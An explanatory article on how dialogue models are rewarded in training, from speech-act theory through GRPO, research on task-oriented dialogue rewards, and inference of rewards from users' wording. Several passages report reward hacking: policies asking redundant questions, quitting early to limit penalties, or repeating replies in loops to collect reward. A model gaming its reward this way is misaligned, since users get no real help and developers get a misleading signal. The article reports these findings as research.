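# Rewarding Dialogue Models for What Users Mean

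## Literal words, intended acts and rewards in conversation

Dialogue models are language models that companies train to hold conversations; ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude all run on them. Such a model first learns to predict text. Later in its training, developers usually apply reinforcement learning. The model produces replies, a procedure gives each reply a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make replies with high rewards more likely. Researchers call the model in this role a policy, meaning a rule that maps the conversation so far to the next reply. The algorithm follows the rewards even where they differ from what the developers intended, so it matters a great deal which replies receive high rewards.

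Choosing what to reward looks easy for a mathematics problem, since a program can check the answer, but it is harder for conversation. People seldom say everything they want, and the wording of a message does not settle what the person is doing with it. A programmer who types "this doesn't compile" may be reporting a fact, asking for a repair, or correcting code the model just wrote. Philosophers of language studied this gap long before dialogue models existed, and machine learning has since adopted some of their vocabulary. The term "illocution-calibrated" in the name of the 2026 training method ICPO, for example, goes back to the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin.

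### Words, acts and effects

Austin's *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) separates three levels of an utterance. Suppose a guest at dinner says "Can you pass the salt?" Taken literally, the guest has asked about a neighbour's abilities (the locutionary act). The guest has also requested the salt (the illocutionary act). The effect on the hearer (the perlocutionary act) may be that the neighbour passes the salt or resents the interruption, but the guest has made the request either way. The *Speech Acts* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a rough test for telling acts from effects, which is whether a speaker can do the thing by saying so. A person can resign by saying "I resign", but nobody can convince a listener by saying "I convince you".

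Philosophers also divide the act itself into force and content. "Is the door shut?", "Shut the door!" and "The door is shut" have the same content, the door's being shut, but differ in force, since the first is a question, the second a command and the third an assertion. Neither force nor content determines the other. Someone who knows only that a speaker made a promise, for example, can't tell what the speaker promised. The distinction matters for dialogue models because an incomplete request, one that lacks information needed to fulfil it, usually has a clear force. "Book me a table" is plainly a request, but it doesn't specify which booking would satisfy it. A model can misread the act, or it can read the act correctly and invent the missing content, and a reward that corrects one of these failures may not correct the other.

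The philosopher Cohen argued in 1964 that a sentence's meaning already guarantees its force, so that "I promise to read that novel" is a promise because of what the words mean. If Cohen were right, a system that fully understood the words would have nothing more to learn about the act. The reply in *Speech Acts* is that a sleeper can mumble "I promise" without promising anything. Even an ordinary sentence like "You'll be more punctual in the future" can be a prediction, a command or a threat. The reply seems sound, and it applies well to typed chat, which lacks tone of voice.

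In 1975, John Searle explained how hearers get from the words to the act in what he called indirect speech acts, in which a speaker performs one act by way of another. The neighbour who is asked for the salt can reason roughly as follows. The guest has asked whether I can pass the salt. The guest can see that I can, so the question would be pointless if it were only a question. I assume that the guest is cooperating and has some point. Being able to do a thing is a precondition for being asked to do it. So the guest is probably asking me to pass the salt. The "Can you...?" pattern is so conventional that hardly anyone reasons it through. "I'm cold", however, works as a request only if the hearer knows about the open window and cares to shut it.

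Searle took the assumption of cooperation from Paul Grice, who distinguished what speakers say from what they mean beyond it. If one colleague proposes coffee and the other answers "I have a class at four", the first takes this as a refusal, though it doesn't literally state one, because the remark would otherwise be irrelevant. Grice called such a conclusion an implicature. Speakers can cancel an implicature without contradicting themselves, for example by adding "but I could do three o'clock", so an inference about what somebody meant is always provisional, and so is any reward based on it.

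### What a reward can pay for

A reward can be attached at any of Austin's three levels. For example, a user might write "Can you book a table for Friday?" to an assistant with access to a restaurant's booking system. The assistant could reply "Yes, I can", "For how many people, and at what time?" or "Done, a table for two at seven."

Rewarding compliance with the literal words favours "Yes, I can", which answers the question but is useless. Rewarding recognition of the intended act favours asking about numbers and time, because the user has made a request but left out half of its content. If the reward is instead based on the effect on the user, and the user rates the reply immediately, the confident booking probably wins because it seems helpful and requires no effort from the user. If four people then turn up at eight on Friday and the booking doesn't match, the same user would rate the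 same reply very differently. A reward based on effects therefore depends heavily on when they are measured.

Recognizing an intention has its own difficulty because the designer can't observe it directly, unlike the user's words and reaction. The designer has to get the information from another source, such as a human annotator or the user's next message.

Developers have started to state this aim in their public documents. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, bases its description of how the company's models should behave on faithfulness to human intent, and treats instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi quotes the spec's warnings against following instructions "only literally", optimizing for immediate approval, and privately deciding what someone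 "really" wants.

### The conversation as a decision problem

To train a policy on conversations, researchers describe them as a sequence of decisions under uncertainty. The user has a goal $g$ that the model cannot see. Write $u_t$ for the user's message at turn $t$ and $a_t$ for the model's reply. Before replying, the model has the history

$$h_t = (u_1, a_1, u_2, a_2, \ldots, u_t).$$

The policy $\pi$ draws a reply $a_t$ from $\pi(\cdot \mid h_t)$. The user's next message follows a distribution $P(u_{t+1} \mid h_t, a_t, g)$ that depends on the history, the reply and the hidden goal. When the conversation $\tau$ ends after $T$ turns, a scorer who knows the goal computes a final reward $R(\tau, g)$. The policy is trained to maximise the average of this reward over users and conversations. In the restaurant case, $R$ might be 1 if the booking has the right party size and time, and 0 otherwise.

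In this setup, a reply may advance the task, and it also shapes what the user says next, and therefore what the model will know on the following turn. Asking "For how many people?" doesn't book anything and is useful only because it leads to a more informative conversation history.

An outcome-only reward is the single number $R$, given at the end of the conversation and shared by every turn. A turn-level reward gives each turn its own score $r_t$, so a good question can be rewarded even if the conversation later goes wrong. Designers can choose when to give a reward separately from what it measures. For example, they can score user satisfaction at every turn, or check only at the end whether the model served the user's intention.

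The most prominent outcome-only scheme is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which an automatic check decides whether an answer is correct, for instance by running code against tests or comparing a number with the known solution. Much of its appeal is that there is no human or model judge to flatter. RLVR usually gives the model a complete problem and ends the episode after a single reply. If the request is incomplete, a guess that is right with probability $p$ receives an average reward of $p$, while a clarifying question receives 0 because the episode ends before the user can answer. Even when the checker works as designed, any guess with some chance of success therefore receives more reward on average than asking.

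RLVR is often combined with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. For each prompt the model generates a group of $G$ replies with rewards $r_1, \ldots, r_G$, and the algorithm computes for each reply an advantage, a measure of how much better it did than the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}.$$

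If one reply out of four is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the correct reply gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update makes every token (word or piece of a word) of the correct reply more likely and every token of the wrong ones less likely. A limit restricts how far one update can move the policy. If all four replies get the same reward, including when all four are wrong, every numerator is zero and the group contributes no learning signal from the reward.

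The same formula works when each member of the group is a whole conversation, but then all of the model's turns in a conversation share one advantage. In one simulated conversation from the restaurant example, the model asks about party size and time, learns that four people are coming at eight, and then enters the wrong date. In another, the model guesses that the user wants a table for two at seven and happens to be right. The rewards are 0 and 1, and the advantages are −1 and +1, so the update makes the model less likely to ask the sensible question and more likely to repeat the lucky guess.

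Credit assignment is the problem of deciding which turns deserve praise or blame for a result. Outcome-only rewards can teach the right lesson despite one unlucky pair, because questions tend to precede correct bookings when averaged over enough conversations. This requires that training include real follow-up turns and that $R$ measure what matters. The rewards are still noisy, and the noise grows with the number of turns that share one score. Turn-level rewards reduce the noise but rely on the designer's judgment of what a good turn looks like, which can be mistaken. For example, a model rewarded for every question will ask about things the user has already said. This is reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

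### Requests that arrive in pieces

Incomplete requests are common enough to matter in practice. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which annotators had to convey a complete task through a chat interface and did so only 34% of the time. The paper's own study measured how models behave when they receive the details gradually.

The method, called sharding, takes a task that already has an automatic scorer and splits its instruction into small pieces. In one example, a school arithmetic problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, loses 2 to melting every 15 minutes and wants 60. The first shard asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other shards supply the rate, the target and the melting, one fact each. The answer to the complete problem is five hours, since Jay gains 12 snowballs an hour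 after melting. A model that answers as soon as it has the rate and the target will say three hours, and then has to abandon that answer when a shard adds the melting.

Laban and colleagues prepared about 600 such instructions across six tasks: Python functions, database queries, software tool calls, arithmetic, table captions and summaries of long document sets. A language model proposed the splits and the researchers checked them by hand. In the tests, another language model usually played the user. It had all the shards and revealed at most one per turn. The tested model received no hint that the request was incomplete, so the scores reflect its default behaviour. On tasks with a right-or-wrong answer, the conversation ended when the model gave a correct solution or the user ran out of shards.

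Across more than 200,000 of these conversations, all fifteen models scored lower with shards than with the complete instruction. On average, they lost 39% of their complete-instruction score. The paper's introduction describes the loss as a fall from about 90 to 65 points, and another summary in the paper puts it at 35%. The models date from 2025 or earlier and include GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so their scores don't show how systems in use at the end of 2026 perform. Among the models tested, stronger performance on complete instructions did little to reduce the loss. o3 and DeepSeek-R1, which reason at length before replying, deteriorated similarly to the others.

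Two controls help to locate the cause. When the researchers gave the models all the shards at once, as a bulleted list, the models kept 95.1% of their original performance, so the rewording had lost little. The two models tested on a translation task that revealed two more sentences per turn showed no such decline, and in that task each batch of sentences can be translated more or less independently. Performance therefore drops when a later message changes the right answer to earlier ones, not simply because the exchange is long.

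The models also became more erratic, which the average doesn't show. Each model attempted each instruction ten times in each format. Laban and colleagues measured aptitude by the 90th-percentile score and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. With sharded instructions, aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%, to a gap of roughly 50 points between good and bad runs of the same task. So the models could often solve the problem, but whether they did depended on how the conversation went. With the sampling randomness set to zero, the two models tested still had a gap of around 30 points.

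Early answers seem to account for much of the problem. In the coding and arithmetic tasks, the average score was 30.9 when the model first attempted a full answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first did so in the last fifth. This is only a correlation, since the reasons a model answers early on some problems and late on others may also affect its success. The length of the answers is also consistent with this explanation. On the coding, database and summary tasks, answers grew longer with each attempt, and final solutions were 20% to 300% longer than those for complete instructions. The researchers think this happened because the models kept building on their own earlier assumptions.

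An attempt to fix the problem provides better evidence. For two models and four tasks, the researchers either added a last turn that restated every shard or had the user repeat all earlier shards at each turn.

| How the model received the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original instruction, one turn | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All shards in one turn | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One shard per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
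| One shard per turn, earlier shards repeated | 61.8 | 65.3 |
| One shard per turn, everything restated at the end | 66.5 | 76.6 |

In the last row, the model has by the final turn the same list of facts that produced 84.4 or 90.9 when given alone, and it has had extra attempts. The remaining difference is the earlier conversation, including the model's own wrong answers. With that history, GPT-4o-mini still scores about 18 points lower and GPT-4o about 14.

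The experiment tested only finished models, so it cannot show which part of their training led them to answer early. The users were also simulated, so the conversations may not be realistic. Laban and colleagues expect real conversations to go worse, because their simulated user never gives up and always supplies everything the task requires before the end.

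## Rewards built on labelled dialogue acts

Before large language models, much of the research on training dialogue systems with rewards concerned narrow services, such as finding a restaurant or booking a train. These systems usually ran several components in sequence. The first translated the user's message into a dialogue act, which consists of a label for what the message does and the details it contains. The second tracked what the user wanted. The policy then chose a dialogue act in reply, and the last component put that act into words.

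*BBQ-Networks* (Lipton, Li and colleagues, 2017) describes a system of this kind for booking cinema tickets. It turned "I'd like to see *Our Kind of Traitor* tonight in Seattle" into a request for a ticket, with the film, time and city filled in as fields called slots. The policy chose from 39 acts, including greeting, thanking and confirming, as well as two for each slot, which were asking the user for its value and stating it. Another component had already interpreted the user's intention, so the policy only had to learn how to respond.

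### A bonus for success and a charge for each turn

The usual reward was a hand-written formula. In *Composite Task-Completion Dialogue Policy Learning via Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2017) trained a travel-planning system on simulated users, with at most $L = 60$ turns per conversation. The system received $2L$ for a successful conversation, $-L$ for a failed one, and $-1$ for every turn to encourage brevity. A conversation succeeded if the system made a travel plan that satisfied the simulated user's constraints.

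This formula can teach a beginner to give up. A policy that talks for 60 turns and fails receives −120, while one that ends the conversation after a single turn receives −61. Peng and colleagues observed that weak policies easily learned to "fail fast" in this way. Suppose that carrying on would take $n$ turns and succeed with probability $p$. Ignoring any discount for later rewards, carrying on is better than stopping after one turn only if

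$$2Lp - L(1-p) - n > -L - 1, \quad\text{that is,}\quad p > \frac{n-1}{3L}.$$

For a 20-turn conversation, the threshold is about 11%. A competent policy easily exceeds it, so quitting is not the best strategy overall, but a policy that starts untrained may never reach that success rate. In the cinema experiments of Lipton and colleagues, a policy that explored at random had no success in thousands of conversations. Both groups got around the problem by adding 100 conversations from a simple rule-based system to the training data. The rule-based system in the cinema experiments succeeded only 18.3% of the time, but that was enough to expose the policy to the large reward.

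The threshold depends on numbers the designer picks. Lipton and colleagues gave 40 points for success and −10 for failure, which raises the threshold to 38% for the same 20 turns. *A Benchmarking Environment for Reinforcement Learning Based Task Oriented Dialogue Management* (2017) gave 20 points for success and subtracted one per turn, with a limit of 25 turns. A successful conversation of 25 turns therefore scores −5, which is worse than failing after one turn.

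### A rule for judging each turn

Tseng, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Transferable Dialogue Systems and User Simulators*, replaced the final score with a rule that judges every turn. The system receives a positive reward if it does one of the following:

- requests a slot that it has not requested before;
- successfully provides an entity, such as a particular hotel;
- correctly answers every additional attribute the user asked for, such as the address and phone number.

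Any other turn receives a negative reward. The earlier *Multi-Agent Task-Oriented Dialog Policy Learning with Role-Aware Reward Decomposition* (2020) also penalised empty replies and late answers, and rewarded completed tasks.

The rule deducts points for asking for the same slot again, which limits the obvious abuse of a reward for questions. However, it defines a useful turn too narrowly. Read literally, it penalizes a system that only confirms a booking time, or that asks again because the user's answer was unclear. The published update also credits each turn's acts only with that turn's reward, so later success cannot make up for a mistake in the rule.

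Tseng and colleagues tested the rule on MultiWOZ, a collection of about 10,400 written conversations between people about hotels, trains, restaurants and other services. They trained a system and a simulated user to imitate these conversations, then let the two talk to each other and applied reinforcement learning, either to the system alone or to both. A separate turn-level rule rewarded the simulated user for giving new information, asking about new attributes and answering questions correctly. The table shows results for 1,000 user goals from the test data.

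| What reinforcement learning trained | Reward | Correct entity | Task success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing (imitation only) | none | 69.8% | 58.0% |
| System | whole dialogue | 81.4% | 70.7% |
| System | each turn | 85.6% | 70.3% |
| System and simulated user | whole dialogue | 82.8% | 71.6% |
| System and simulated user | each turn | 86.5% | 73.0% |

Reinforcement learning with either reward produced most of the gain in success. The turn-level rule made the system about four points better at finding the right entity, but it raised task success only when the simulated user trained as well. In a second test, the jointly trained systems replied to fixed human conversations, and success was 73.5% with the turn-level rule and 69.4% with the dialogue-level reward. This is evidence that the turn-level rule's advantage did not come simply from the simulated user becoming easier to serve.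 When the researchers supplied the correct record of the user's wishes, the gap shrank to one point, 86.7% against 85.7%.

The advantage may not carry over to other systems. In *Jointly Reinforced User Simulator and Task-oriented Dialog System with Simplified Generative Architecture*, Liu, Ou and colleagues (2022) built both the system and the simulated user on GPT-2, an early language model, and found that a plain reward for success did better than a turn-level reward modelled on the 2021 rule.

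### Learning the reward from human conversations

In *Guided Dialog Policy Learning*, Takanobu, Zhu and Huang (2019) objected to hand-written rewards. A penalty for each turn may lead a system to book a three-star hotel without checking that the user would accept one. A bonus for success requires knowing the user's goal, which is rarely available outside a simulation and can change during the conversation. Their method, GDPL, instead learns a reward from the MultiWOZ conversations, on the assumption that people's choices reveal what they are trying to achieve.

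The method adds a second model, the reward estimator $f_\omega(s,a)$, which scores each pair of state $s$ and system reply $a$. The state summarizes the conversation so far: the user's latest acts, the system's previous acts, the record of slots and the number of matches in the database. The reply is a set of dialogue acts, because one turn can do several things.

Training starts with the policy imitating the human replies, and then repeats a cycle. The policy holds conversations with a simulated user, while the algorithm draws a sample of human conversations for comparison. The estimator changes so as to score the human pairs above the policy's pairs, by maximising

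$$J_f(\omega) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \text{human}}[f_\omega(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim \pi}[f_\omega(s,a)].$$

Next, the policy learns from the estimator's scores. Its reward for a turn is

$$\hat r(s,a) = f_\omega(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s),$$

and it maximises the discounted sum of these rewards over the rest of the conversation. The second term is larger for replies the policy seldom chooses, which discourages it from settling on one reply when several would do. The cycle then begins again, and the estimator has to tell people apart from a somewhat better policy. Researchers call this arrangement adversarial learning. Liu and Lane (2018), in *Adversarial Learning of Task-Oriented Neural Dialog Models*, had already learned rewards this way for restaurant search, but their estimator judged whole conversations.

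Takanobu and colleagues compared GDPL with three systems trained on the hand-written reward (80 for success, −40 for failure, −1 per turn) and with Liu and Lane's method. A conversation counted as successful if the system supplied all the requested information and its bookings met every constraint. The simulated user followed hand-written rules.

| System | Reward | Average turns | Success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
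| GP-MBCM | hand-written | 3.0 | 28.9% |
| ACER | hand-written | 10.5 | 50.8% |
| PPO | hand-written | 9.8 | 59.1% |
| Liu and Lane's method | learned, whole dialogue | 12.5 | 61.2% |
| GDPL, rewards added up and paid at the end | learned | 7.5 | 76.4% |
| GDPL | learned, each turn | 7.6 | 86.5% |
| Human conversations | none | 7.4 | 75.0% |

PPO uses the same policy and training algorithm as GDPL, so the 27-point gap between them comes from the reward. Giving the learned reward only at the end of the dialogue accounts for about 17 of those points, and giving it turn by turn adds the other 10. GP-MBCM shows the harm that the per-turn penalty can do, since it packed many acts into very few turns and usually failed. The human score is a poor upper limit, because the people playing users probably forgot to ask for some of the information their instructions listed.

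The success rates depended heavily on the simulated user. When it was a neural network, which often replied unreasonably, GDPL's rate fell to 19.7% and PPO's to 18.3%. Human judges preferred GDPL to PPO on task success in 59 of 100 pairs of conversations and preferred PPO in 10, but those conversations used the rule-based simulated user.

That simulated user also passed its dialogue acts directly to the policy, so GDPL never had to infer an intention from a sentence. Takanobu, Zhu and colleagues later put the GDPL policy into a complete system that had to read and write sentences (*Is Your Goal-Oriented Dialog Model Performing Really Well?*, 2020). Its success rate was 54.1%, against 80.9% for a hand-written policy in an otherwise identical system. With human users, the system with the hand-written policy had a success rate of 62%.

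The same evaluation gives some evidence that labelling acts is useful. When the researchers replaced the component that recognised acts with models that recorded only slot values, success fell from 80.9% to between 17% and 28%. A user who wants to confirm the time of a booking may add no new slot value, in which case the policy receives no information about what the user is doing. However, the comparison probably overstates the value of act labels, because the replacement models also made many mistakes about the slots.

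Li, Lee and colleagues (2020) raised a different doubt in *Guided Dialogue Policy Learning without Adversarial Learning in the Loop*. GDPL could select any number of acts in one turn, which makes it easier to cover everything the user might want. Li and colleagues instead made the policy choose one of 300 common combinations of acts. Their version of the adversarial method levelled off at about 81% success, compared with about 87% for the hand-written reward. The best result, 98.5%, came from training an estimator beforehand, freezing it and adding its score to the hand-written reward. The learned reward helped, but in this experiment it worked best alongside the bonus for success, which still requires a known goal.

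### What the adversarial training contributed

Shimoyama, Morimura and colleagues (2023) found in *Why Guided Dialog Policy Learning performs well?* that adversarial training in GDPL, among other things, stopped the system from repeating itself. This is much simpler than learning what people value in a reply, which GDPL's success had suggested its estimator did.

They removed the second term of $J_f$, so the estimator learned only to give high scores to what people do. The policy could then collect a positive reward each time it repeated an approved reply in the same state. In their example, the user keeps asking for details of a restaurant and the system keeps answering "Would you like to try abc restaurant?" Longer conversations brought more reward, so these loops became more frequent as training went on, whereas the hand-written penalty per turn had encouraged policies to stop too soon.

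The full objective prevents the loops, as becomes clear when it is written as a sum over all pairs:

$$J_f(\omega) = \sum_{s,a} f_\omega(s,a)\,\bigl(p_{\text{human}}(s,a) - p_\pi(s,a)\bigr).$$

If the policy produces a pair more often than people do, the bracket is negative and the estimator lowers that pair's score. A policy that keeps repeating the same reply therefore soon gets no benefit from it.

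Adversarial training also caused GDPL's success rate to start falling after about ten rounds, because the policy increasingly told users that nothing matched their request. The simulated user then ends the conversation, even if a suitable booking exists. The decline did not occur when Shimoyama and colleagues removed conversations containing this dialogue act from the human data.

Their alternative trains the estimator once on human conversations, keeps it fixed and subtracts 30,000 points whenever the same reply recurs in the same state. It did better than GDPL in tests with the rule-based simulated user, so a fixed score for resembling human conversation and a hand-written penalty for repetition could replace the adversarial part. The 2021 rule discourages repetition more mildly, by rewarding a request for a slot only the first time.

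### The closed world these rewards needed

All of these methods relied on a short list of things a speaker could do. MultiWOZ has 166 system acts and 66 user acts, few enough for a program to check whether the system has already asked a question or left one unanswered. People had to label the acts in thousands of conversations. The users' goals were also known, because the people who played users in MultiWOZ were given them in advance and the simulated users drew theirs from a similar list. Zhang, Takanobu and colleagues (2020) call such goals "somehow 'enumerable'" in their survey *Recent Advances and Challenges in Task-oriented Dialog Systems*.

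They also report that annotation is slow and expensive, and that most systems have the list of acts and slots built in. Moving from restaurants to another service therefore means analysing the new task and redesigning parts of the model. For open conversation, nobody can write the list in advance. Someone who shares bad news or thinks aloud about a career change has no slots to fill, and there may be no goal that a scorer could check at the end.

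*WeaSuL^π* (Khandelwal, 2021) adapted GDPL's method to open conversation by dropping the dialogue acts. The policy's action is a whole sentence, and human labels are replaced by three automatic measures of whether the reply is relevant to the conversation, is coherent, and follows on from the system's previous reply. This removes most of the labelling, but none of them measures whether the system understood what the user was doing. If a user writes "this doesn't compile" to correct the system's code, a general explanation of compiler errors could score well on all three.

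## Inferring the reward from what a speaker chose to say

A system without labelled dialogue acts can still learn about a user's intention from their wording, if it has a model of how people choose words. A traveller who asks for "the JetBlue flight" might have picked out the same flight as "the expensive one" or "the one at two o'clock", so the wording is evidence that this traveller cares about the airline. Some researchers use this kind of evidence to infer the user's reward function, a rule that scores each outcome by how well it fits the user's preferences. In principle, a developer could then train a dialogue model on the inferred reward without having an annotator label the message or waiting for the user's reaction.

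### The Rational Speech Acts framework

In 2012, the cognitive scientists Michael Frank and Noah Goodman put Grice's idea of implicature into mathematical form. The resulting framework, Rational Speech Acts (RSA), has three levels, which Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021) describe in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*.

At the bottom is a literal listener, $L_0$, who rules out whatever conflicts with the words and learns nothing else from them. Let $\theta$ be one possible set of preferences, and let $T(u,\theta)$ be 1 if the utterance $u$ is true of those preferences and 0 if not. Then

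$$L_0(\theta \mid u) \propto P(\theta)\,T(u,\theta),$$

where $P(\theta)$ is the listener's belief before hearing anything. Next comes a speaker, $S_1$, who knows $\theta$ and chooses words by their effect on the literal listener. An utterance is useful if it leads that listener to the truth, and less useful if it has a high cost $C(u)$, for example because it is long:

$$S_1(u \mid \theta) \propto \exp\bigl(\alpha\,[\log L_0(\theta \mid u) - C(u)]\bigr).$$

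The larger $\alpha$ is, the more reliably the speaker picks the most useful utterance. Finally, a pragmatic listener, $L_1$, applies Bayes' rule to work out which preferences would have made this speaker likely to say these words:

$$L_1(\theta \mid u) \propto P(\theta)\,S_1(u \mid \theta).$$

Suppose a travel assistant has two equally common kinds of customer. Some care only about price, while others want a low price and a direct route. All of them could truthfully ask for "a flight" or "a cheap flight", but "a cheap direct flight" fits only those who want a direct route. With $\alpha = 1$ and no costs, the three levels give these probabilities:

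| Utterance | Literal listener: customer wants a direct route | Price-only customer says this | Direct-route customer says this | Pragmatic listener: customer wants a direct route |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "a flight" | 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| "a cheap flight" | 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |
| "a cheap direct flight" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 100% |

If the customer wants a direct route, the literal listener guesses this correctly with probability 1/2, 1/2 and 1 for the three phrases. Scaled to add up to one, these give the probabilities that the customer says each phrase, which are 25%, 25% and 50%. A customer who cares only about price says each of the two true phrases half the time. When the pragmatic listener hears "a cheap flight", the probability that the customer cares only about price is therefore $0.5/(0.5+0.25) = 2/3$. This is the likelier reading because a customer who wanted a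 direct route would probably have mentioned it.

The difference can change what the assistant should do. To turn a belief into a reward, the designer can average each action's score over the possible preferences:

$$\hat r(a) = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid u)\,r_\theta(a).$$

Suppose a customer says "a cheap flight", and the assistant can book either a cheap flight with a stop or a more expensive direct one.

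| | Cheap flight with a stop | Direct flight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score for a price-only customer | 10 | 5 |
| Score for a direct-route customer | 2 | 10 |
| Average reward, literal reading | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Average reward, pragmatic reading | 7.3 | 6.7 |

If GRPO compared two conversations, one booking each flight, their advantages would be −1 and +1 under the literal reading. The pragmatic reading would reverse the signs, so the speaker model determines which booking training reinforces. The advantages would be this large even though the rewards are close, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation.

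The inference depends on a prior and a list of things the speaker could have said instead, both of which the designer has to supply. If the prior is that four in five customers want a direct route, the pragmatic listener who hears "a cheap flight" still gives that preference a probability of about 71%. Without "a cheap direct flight" on the list, both kinds of customer would choose equally between the remaining phrases, and the pragmatic reading would be the same as the literal one. Scontras and colleagues point out that how to choose the alternatives is an open problem in RSA research.

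### Words for this choice and for later ones

A customer's message can reveal preferences that also apply to later bookings. *Inferring Rewards from Language in Context* (Lin, Fried and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that infers preferences from both what a user requests and how they word the request. In one example, a user asks for a JetBlue flight that happens to be expensive. The choice of flight alone suggests that the user may like JetBlue, high prices or both. The wording suggests a preference for JetBlue but leaves open whether the user would prefer a cheaper flight, other things being equal.

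The researchers collected messages from a game in which one person played a customer and another played an assistant. The customer received eight secret preference weights, each between −1 and 1, on features such as airline and price. In each round both players saw three flights. The customer described the best one in the first round, and in later rounds the assistant could either choose without help or ask for another description. A correct choice earned 25 points, a wrong one lost 100 and a request for help lost 20, so customers had a reason to give information that would help in later rounds. The 813 games produced 2,568 messages. Some identified a flight only by its exact price, some listed the customer's general likes and dislikes, and many, such as "one stop that is short", partly combined the two.

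The model of the speaker mixes these two purposes. If $M$ is the set of flights on offer,

$$S_1(u \mid \theta, M) = \lambda\,p_{\text{action}}(u \mid \theta, M) + (1-\lambda)\,p_{\text{reward}}(u \mid \theta).$$

The action term assumes that the customer finds the best flight under $\theta$ and picks words that would lead an ordinary instruction-following model to choose it. The reward term measures how well the words describe $\theta$, regardless of which flights are available. Lin and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.5. After each message, the model uses Bayes' rule to update its probability distribution over all eight weights.

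For the test, the researchers generated 1,000 new sets of three flights and counted how often the best flight under the inferred preferences was also the best under the true ones.

| Evidence about preferences | Accuracy on new flights |
| --- | --- |
| None (random choice) | 33.3% |
| The flight the message asks for | 52.8% |
| The message as a description of preferences | 57.8% |
| Both | 59.1% |

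For comparison, knowing three of the eight weights exactly and nothing about the others would give 60.2%. Combining the sources clearly beats looking only at the requested flight, the usual approach in earlier work. It also beats using only the description, but by a small, statistically significant 1.3 points. Modelling the speaker seems to matter more. Two versions that went directly from words to preferences, without considering what else the customer might have said, reached only 53.6% and 52.7%. The test games were the 91 with the highest scores, in which the players had communicated best, so ordinary users may be harder to interpret.

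Descriptions helped most at the beginning, because customers tended to mention their strongest preferences. After that, customers often repeated themselves, and their choices of flight became more useful because each new choice gave some information about every feature.

A fixed half-and-half mixture also treats every message the same way. When Lin and colleagues let the model use whichever source worked better in each round, which requires knowing the answers, accuracy rose to 62.9%. A real assistant can't choose so easily, because a customer who says "i like the cheap jetblue flight" may mean that they like JetBlue, or may only want that flight and be naming the airline to identify it.

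### How far ahead the speaker is planning

Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues (2022), in *Linguistic communication as (inverse) reward design*, treat this ambiguity as uncertainty about the speaker's horizon, meaning how many future decisions the speaker expects the words to guide. They imagine a guide who knows which mushrooms are tasty and advises a forager. The guide can give an instruction, such as to take the spotted red mushroom, or a description, such as that blue mushrooms are worth −2 points. The forager will use the advice at $H$ patches, but the guide can see only the first.

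The speaker in ordinary RSA tries to give the listener true beliefs. This guide tries to get the forager good mushrooms, and chooses words to maximise

$$U(u) = U_{\text{present}}(u) + (H-1)\,U_{\text{future}}(u),$$

where the first term is the expected reward in the visible patch and the second is the average over patches that the forager might visit later. In simulations with patches of three mushrooms, guides who cared only about the visible patch often gave instructions. With a horizon longer than two patches, they gave only descriptions. They might even describe a feature that no mushroom in the visible patch had, because it would matter most later.

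Inverse reward design reverses this reasoning. The listener treats the advice as a stand-in for the guide's full reward function and infers which reward function would have made that advice a good choice. The inference depends on the guide's horizon. If the guide is thinking only about this patch, advice to take the spotted red mushroom shows that it is the best of the three. If the guide had many patches in mind, the same advice would suggest that spots or redness are good in general.

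Inference in the simulations worked best when the listener knew the guide's horizon. When the guide was thinking about one patch and the listener assumed a longer horizon, the listener generalised too far and did worse than one who took the words literally. Sumers and colleagues then let the listener infer the horizon and the rewards together:

$$L_1(\theta \mid s, u) \propto \sum_H S_1(u \mid \theta, s, H)\,P(H)\,P(\theta),$$

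where $s$ is the visible patch. This listener can use the type of advice as a clue, since short-sighted guides favour instructions. It drew more cautious conclusions and avoided the losses that came from assuming the wrong horizon.

The same researchers tested the idea on people in *How to talk so AI will learn* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2022). Participants advised tourists who would visit one, two or four patches, and chose each piece of advice from menus of instructions and descriptions. The 99 people who passed the comprehension and attention checks gave 2,772 pieces of advice. They preferred instructions for tourists visiting a single patch and descriptions for the others, as the theory predicts.

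The researchers then gave this advice to several simulated listeners and calculated how well each would do in other patches. Always picking the best mushroom would bring an average reward of 1.75. They also used each listener's inferences as the starting point for a reinforcement learner, which then learned from its own choices. The last column shows its regret, the total reward it lost over 25 choices compared with always picking the best mushroom.

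| Listener | Average reward in other patches | Regret after 25 choices |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No advice | – | 12.14 |
| Literal | 0.79 | 10.23 |
| Pragmatic, assumes one patch | 0.83 | 9.76 |
| Pragmatic, assumes four patches | 0.91 | 9.67 |
| Pragmatic, knows the horizon | 0.93 | 9.42 |
| Pragmatic, infers the horizon | 0.94 | 9.55 |

The listener that treated the horizon as unknown did almost as well as the one that knew the number of patches, and its average reward was even slightly higher. Participants evidently didn't plan exactly as the theory assumed, even when the researchers controlled how many patches the tourist would visit. The listeners with a fixed horizon also beat the literal listener in this experiment. This doesn't contradict the simulations, because the failure there occurred when every guide was thinking about a single patch, and many guides in the experiment were planning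 for two or four.

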